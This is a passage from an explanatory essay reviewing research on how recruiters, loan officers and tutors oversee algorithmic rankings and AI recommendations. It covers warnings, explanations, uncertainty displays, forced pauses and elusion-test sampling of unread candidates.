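The warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages people opened for the first job. The increase for the second job was about as large but not statistically significant, although the warned group also opened more chat histories. Neither the warning nor the reminder significantly improved selections, and in Malin and colleagues' analysis neither changed how strongly an even search was linked to a good selection.

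Warned participants did rate their own decisions more highly. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted assessments unchecked, so the rating partly reflects effort. Recruiters might therefore tell their firm that a warning had helped even if their shortlists were no better.

The task may have been too easy for a warning to make much difference, since every group found more than four of the five best applicants. People who opened more detail pages tended to select better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. A list of 100 leaves more room for improvement but takes much longer to read. We can't tell from the experiment whether a warning would get our payroll recruiter to read past position 30.

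Kupfer and colleagues also varied the overview page. Half of the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on the overview (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job). But both groups opened about the same number of details and selected equally good applicants, so splitting up the score had no measurable benefit.

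The researchers suggest that firms could go further by planting errors in the system and pointing out the ones people miss. They cite experiments on industrial process control, in which people relied less on a system after experiencing its errors in training. A recruitment firm could plant a weak fictional CV near the top of the list to test for commission errors, and a strong one at position 70 to test whether anybody reads that far.

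### Real and random explanations

An explanation could help a professional better judge a recommendation she is already looking at. *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) tested this with ten job seekers, ten company representatives and ten recruiters. Each recruiter saw five candidates for a vacancy, in random order, and chose the best match.

Participants did the task twice with the same five options. In one round, the explanations showed how much weight the model had given to facts such as work experience. In the other, the researchers replaced these weights with random ones. Participants could view each explanation as text, a bar chart or a diagram of connections.

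The real explanations did not significantly improve anything. Recruiters scored 1.4 out of 3 for correctness with them and 1.8 with the random ones, and took 282 seconds instead of 299. They found the real explanations slightly more useful, but not significantly so.

Most participants decided in the first round, and only seven of the 30 changed their choice in the second. The real and random explanations also listed the same facts and differed mainly in phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important". Participants used the explanations to learn about the candidates, then weighed the facts themselves. Some described work experience as the model's main argument even when the random explanation had given it little weight.

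This makes the study a weak test of whether explanations can help, especially since every participant had one. It is better evidence that people read their own reasons into an explanation. The measure of correctness is also debatable. The right answer was the match that had progressed furthest on a Chinese job site, so a recruiter with a good reason for choosing someone else would have been marked wrong.

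Real explanations can also mislead. One participant switched to the wrong candidate because thicker lines in the diagram made that candidate's connection to the job look stronger. Schellingerhout and colleagues recommend showing the strengths and weaknesses of each match instead of trying to persuade people that the model is right. *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI*, an online experiment with a mock job recommender, also found that explanations had little effect on people's trust in the algorithm or their understanding of the match.

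### Loan officers who saw the algorithm's reasons

Explanations worked better in a field experiment with loan officers, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Some officers saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. They did not disagree with it much more often than before, but they chose better when to disagree. They were more likely to override it when its reasons seemed to contradict each other or did not fit the case.

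As a result, officers wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity improved without much change in their criterion, whereas general distrust shifts the criterion without improving sensitivity. Lu adds that too much disagreement made decisions worse, because the algorithm was already very accurate. He gives no figures in the interview, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

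Another field experiment, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, suggests that explanations help most when people have plenty of other information. Evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both explanations and a lot of information about the case. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that contextual information improved performance on average, but AI predictions did not. An employer might therefore do better to give its staff more information about each case than about the software. The extra reading would take time, which could reduce the number of cases they get to.

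### Whether people open explanations at all

Participants in most explanation experiments see the explanation automatically, but professionals often have to click to see it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let people choose whether to see it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes how 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided on real $10,000 loans for pairs of unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by the AI and the other high risk.

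About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that participants who got a $1 bonus if the borrower repaid looked at the predictions more often than those who got a fixed $0.50 bonus, but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations.

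Chan attributes this to willful ignorance. An explanation could reveal that the AI had penalised a borrower for race or gender, which would make it uncomfortable to follow a profitable recommendation. When the experiment used arbitrary details instead of demographic ones, the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. Participants who learned from an explanation that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally.

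In a second experiment without this moral conflict, participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation of a high risk score. The borrower had not worked for two years, and the explanation would reveal whether this gap had caused the score. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the cause, the score was probably too high. But participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for it. When a short tutorial explained how the two pieces of information were related, they were willing to pay 23.7% more.

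The payroll recruiter faces the same problem with the woman ranked 64th. She knows from the phone call that the woman ran a payroll, but not why the software ranked her so low. If an explanation shows that the job title caused the low rank, the recruiter can discount it and look for other people with misleading titles. If it shows that the woman lives too far away, her payroll experience is not enough reason to discount the rank. A professional who believes she knows more than the software may think she does not need the explanation, even though her extra knowledge makes it useful. Chan did not test this on recruiters, but a tutorial of this kind would be easy to try.

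### Uncertain ranks and a second table

Software could also show how uncertain its ranking is. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a prototype that does this for a large hiring platform. The prototype could change which files rank high enough for a recruiter to read, but it would not make her read more of them.

The prototype starts by randomly hiding parts of a candidate's data and calculating the score again. Repeating this many times produces a range of scores for each candidate. The software then draws one score per candidate from these ranges, ranks everyone, and repeats the draw many times. If a candidate comes third in 200 out of 1,000 draws, the probability of rank 3 is 20%. The expected rank is the average of the possible ranks, weighted by their probabilities:

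expected rank = sum of (rank × probability of that rank)

The main table orders candidates by expected rank. A second table shows candidates with high entropy, a standard measure of how widely the probability is spread:

entropy = − sum of (probability × natural logarithm of probability)

Two invented candidates show what these measures do.

| Candidate | Possible ranks, all equally likely | Expected rank | Entropy | Standard deviation |
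|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 90 | 50 | 0.69 | 40 |
| B | Every rank from 45 to 55 | 50 | 2.40 | 3.2 |

Candidates A and B have the same expected rank, but a recruiter would probably rather know about A, who might belong near the top. Entropy is higher for B because it depends on how many ranks are likely, not how far apart they are. The standard deviation is higher for A, which makes it the better measure here. Nair and colleagues also calculate the variance of the ranks, which is the square of the standard deviation, so a designer could use the variance to choose candidates for the second table.

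The researchers compared the usual top 50 with the top 50 by expected rank for 16 jobs, assuming a pool of 1,000 candidates for each. Their similarity scores imply that the two lists shared 20 names for a payroll specialist, 41 for a warehouse job and only one for a sales executive. They conclude that the usual order can be arbitrary. The lists may instead differ because hiding parts of a CV distorts the ranking, since a payroll specialist should get a lower score when her payroll experience is hidden.

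In a simulation where the researchers knew the true order and added noise to the scores, expected ranks came closer to that order than single scores did. Nobody knows the true order of the real candidates, so it is unclear which of the two lists was better for the 16 jobs.

The only test with people was a half-day focus group of 30 recruiters, human resources professionals and policymakers. They liked the basic idea but said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews and would probably need training. One participant pointed out that a separate table might make the candidates look uncertain, when the uncertainty is in the software's assessment of them. The researchers are considering mixing both groups of candidates in one list. They have not yet measured whether recruiters open more files of candidates the software cannot assess or choose better people.

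By contrast, Fabris and colleagues did measure choices, and found that a simpler change, showing full profiles without a click, modestly reduced position bias.

### Tools without a recommendation

A more radical change is to remove the recommendation and give people tools for examining the evidence themselves. This change targets judgement, and Benk and Miller tested it directly in their word-puzzle experiment. A recommendation lowered people's criterion without significantly changing their accuracy. People who had only the tools kept nearly the same criterion as those without any help.

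Adding the tools to a recommendation did not have this effect. Participants who got both had a criterion 0.21 lower than those without help, almost the same difference as with a recommendation alone. The influence of the recommendation also grew during the experiment. Participants did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten without feedback, and those who had a plain or explained recommendation lowered their criterion further in the second ten. People in every group got better at telling true themes from false ones, and those with only the tools improved most.

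Decisions took 48.5 seconds without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds with one. For a recruiter reading 30 files, the same difference would add about ten minutes.

It is debatable whether the stable criterion is worth this time. Benk and Miller argue that overseers need one to detect errors reliably. But their participants were very strict to begin with, so a lower criterion could also mean that they missed fewer true themes. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm each kind of error does. In a fraud office, accepting a false sign of fraud starts an investigation, so a supervisor may well prefer the slower tool. If the payroll recruiter is too generous, she only sends a wasted message.

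### Judging first and forced pauses

A professional could also form her own view before seeing the system's. Kupfer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which some participants saw an automated ranking of candidates before reading about them, and others saw it afterwards. Those who saw the ranking first were less satisfied with their decision and less confident in their own ability. This is a reason to let people judge first, but satisfaction is a poor measure of oversight, as the dashboard experiment shows.

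Caseworkers in Douglas County formed a view before opening the risk score, and the score rarely changed it. Forming a view first may have kept them from following wrong scores, but it may also have kept them from using correct ones. Comparing them with teams that saw the score first could show how much the order mattered.

Making a judgment before seeing the system's output is harder with a ranked list than with a single case. A recruiter cannot read 180,000 CVs before she looks at the ranking, so software has to choose which ones she reads. It could give her the top 30 in random order and hide their ranks until she has judged each one. That should remove trust bias within those 30, but she would still not see anyone ranked lower, such as the woman at position 64.

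A forced pause makes people wait before they can see or accept a recommendation. It is one example of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. However, extra time does not always lead to more reading. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters given the weakest software spent longer on each application but did not open significantly more information.

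When the total time is fixed, a pause can reduce reading depth. If the payroll recruiter has half an hour and needs a minute per file, a ten-second pause on each file reduces the number she can read from 30 to about 26. She would have to judge those 26 considerably better to make up for the four she no longer reaches.

### Three months of checking an AI tutor

Hour-long experiments cannot show how people feel about checking after several weeks. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, besides teaching and grading, the tutors had to review at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

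The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. They also lacked a shared standard for good answers. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and wanted the opposite in another.

In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, discuss them with each other and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers used that feedback once to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors especially liked the filter and the discussions. Seven of the eight felt more competent at the task afterwards, and the other felt as competent as before. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered, and they rated the workload as somewhat less tolerable than before the changes.

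Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens cannot replace visible results or an agreed standard, which somebody in the organisation has to set. The evidence is limited because the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, there was no comparison group, and exams may have added to their workload. The researchers studied the quality of the work and did not count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

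The same problems seem likely in recruiting. If the payroll recruiter reports that the software underrates office assistants and the next list looks the same, she has little reason to report anything again. An employer could show her what changed because of her report, but only if someone has the time and authority to change the model.

The required reviews would have covered only about a fifth of the students' 2,493 interactions with the assistant. Tutors who use the filter to choose the most interesting conversations may enjoy the work more, but the errors they find are a poor guide to how common errors are in the rest.

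### Sampling the unread part of a list

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search large collections of documents for evidence. Software sorts the documents by predicted relevance, and the lawyers read only those near the top. To estimate how many relevant documents they have missed, they can read a random sample of the rest. This is called an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of unread documents that are relevant.

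A recruiter can use the same test on a ranked list. In the example of 100 candidates, she reads the first 30 files, and eight suitable people are among the other 70. If she picks 14 of those 70 at random, the sample will contain on average

14 × 8 ÷ 70 = 1.6 suitable people.

The chance that it contains none of the eight is

(56/70) × (55/69) × (54/68) × … × (49/63) ≈ 0.15.

Each fraction is the chance that one more of the eight is among the 56 files she leaves unread. About 15% of the time, she would find nobody suitable and might wrongly conclude that the rest of the list was worthless. If she did this with five similar lists in a week, she would read 70 extra files containing eight suitable people on average, and the chance of finding none across all five would be less than one in 10,000.

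With a random sample, a recruiter reads more files, but the main benefit is that she can find out whether she is right to distrust the ranking. In this example, reading positions 31 to 44 instead would also yield 1.6 of the eight suitable people, because they are evenly spread. If the ranking still worked below position 30, those 14 files would yield more than a random sample. But she would learn nothing from them about the people at the bottom, whom the software may have underrated most.

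Her own mistakes affect the estimate. With her usual judgement, she accepts 90% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable ones, so she would accept about 2.7 people from the sample, and nearly half of them would be unsuitable. The apparent elusion rate would be 19% when the real one is 11%. A firm that knows her acceptance rates can correct for this:

real rate = (apparent rate − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1)

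A second reader could provide those rates by checking some of the same files.

The test covers only the files from which she draws the sample. If the database of 180,000 CVs contained eight suitable people, a random sample of 14 would find one of them about once in 1,600 attempts. To look for people whom the software left out, she should sample from a smaller group, such as positions 101 to 500 or the results of a manual search. At a minute per file, 14 files take about a quarter of an hour. None of the experiments described here tried elusion tests with recruiters, so the case for using them in recruiting rests on this arithmetic.

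### Tests on professionals who doubt the system

Few of these changes have been tested on professionals, and none of the studies selected participants for their distrust of the system. The participants were students in the tests of warnings, and members of the public in the experiments on opening explanations and on working without a recommendation.

The ten recruiters in the study of real and random explanations come closest to professionals who distrust the ranking. They rated their trust in the recommendations at 5.35 out of 10 with random explanations and 5.55 with real ones, while the job seekers rated theirs above 7. Participants who were reluctant to trust the system were especially likely to rely on their own knowledge instead. Ten recruiters were too few to test whether explanations worked differently for the most sceptical.

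Lu discusses how professional loan officers disagreed with the algorithm, but not whether they distrusted it. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found some evidence about attitudes in the records of another lender, whose officers decided on small-business loans after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into figures). They added less when they showed algorithm aversion or were mentally tired.

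These patterns come from company data rather than an experiment, so aversion may not have caused the lower profits. They still suggest that an employer should give a sceptical professional time to gather information the software lacks, and should consider how it evaluates her. Soft information was more valuable when the lender judged its officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved, whereas the payroll recruiter's target is based only on the number of messages.
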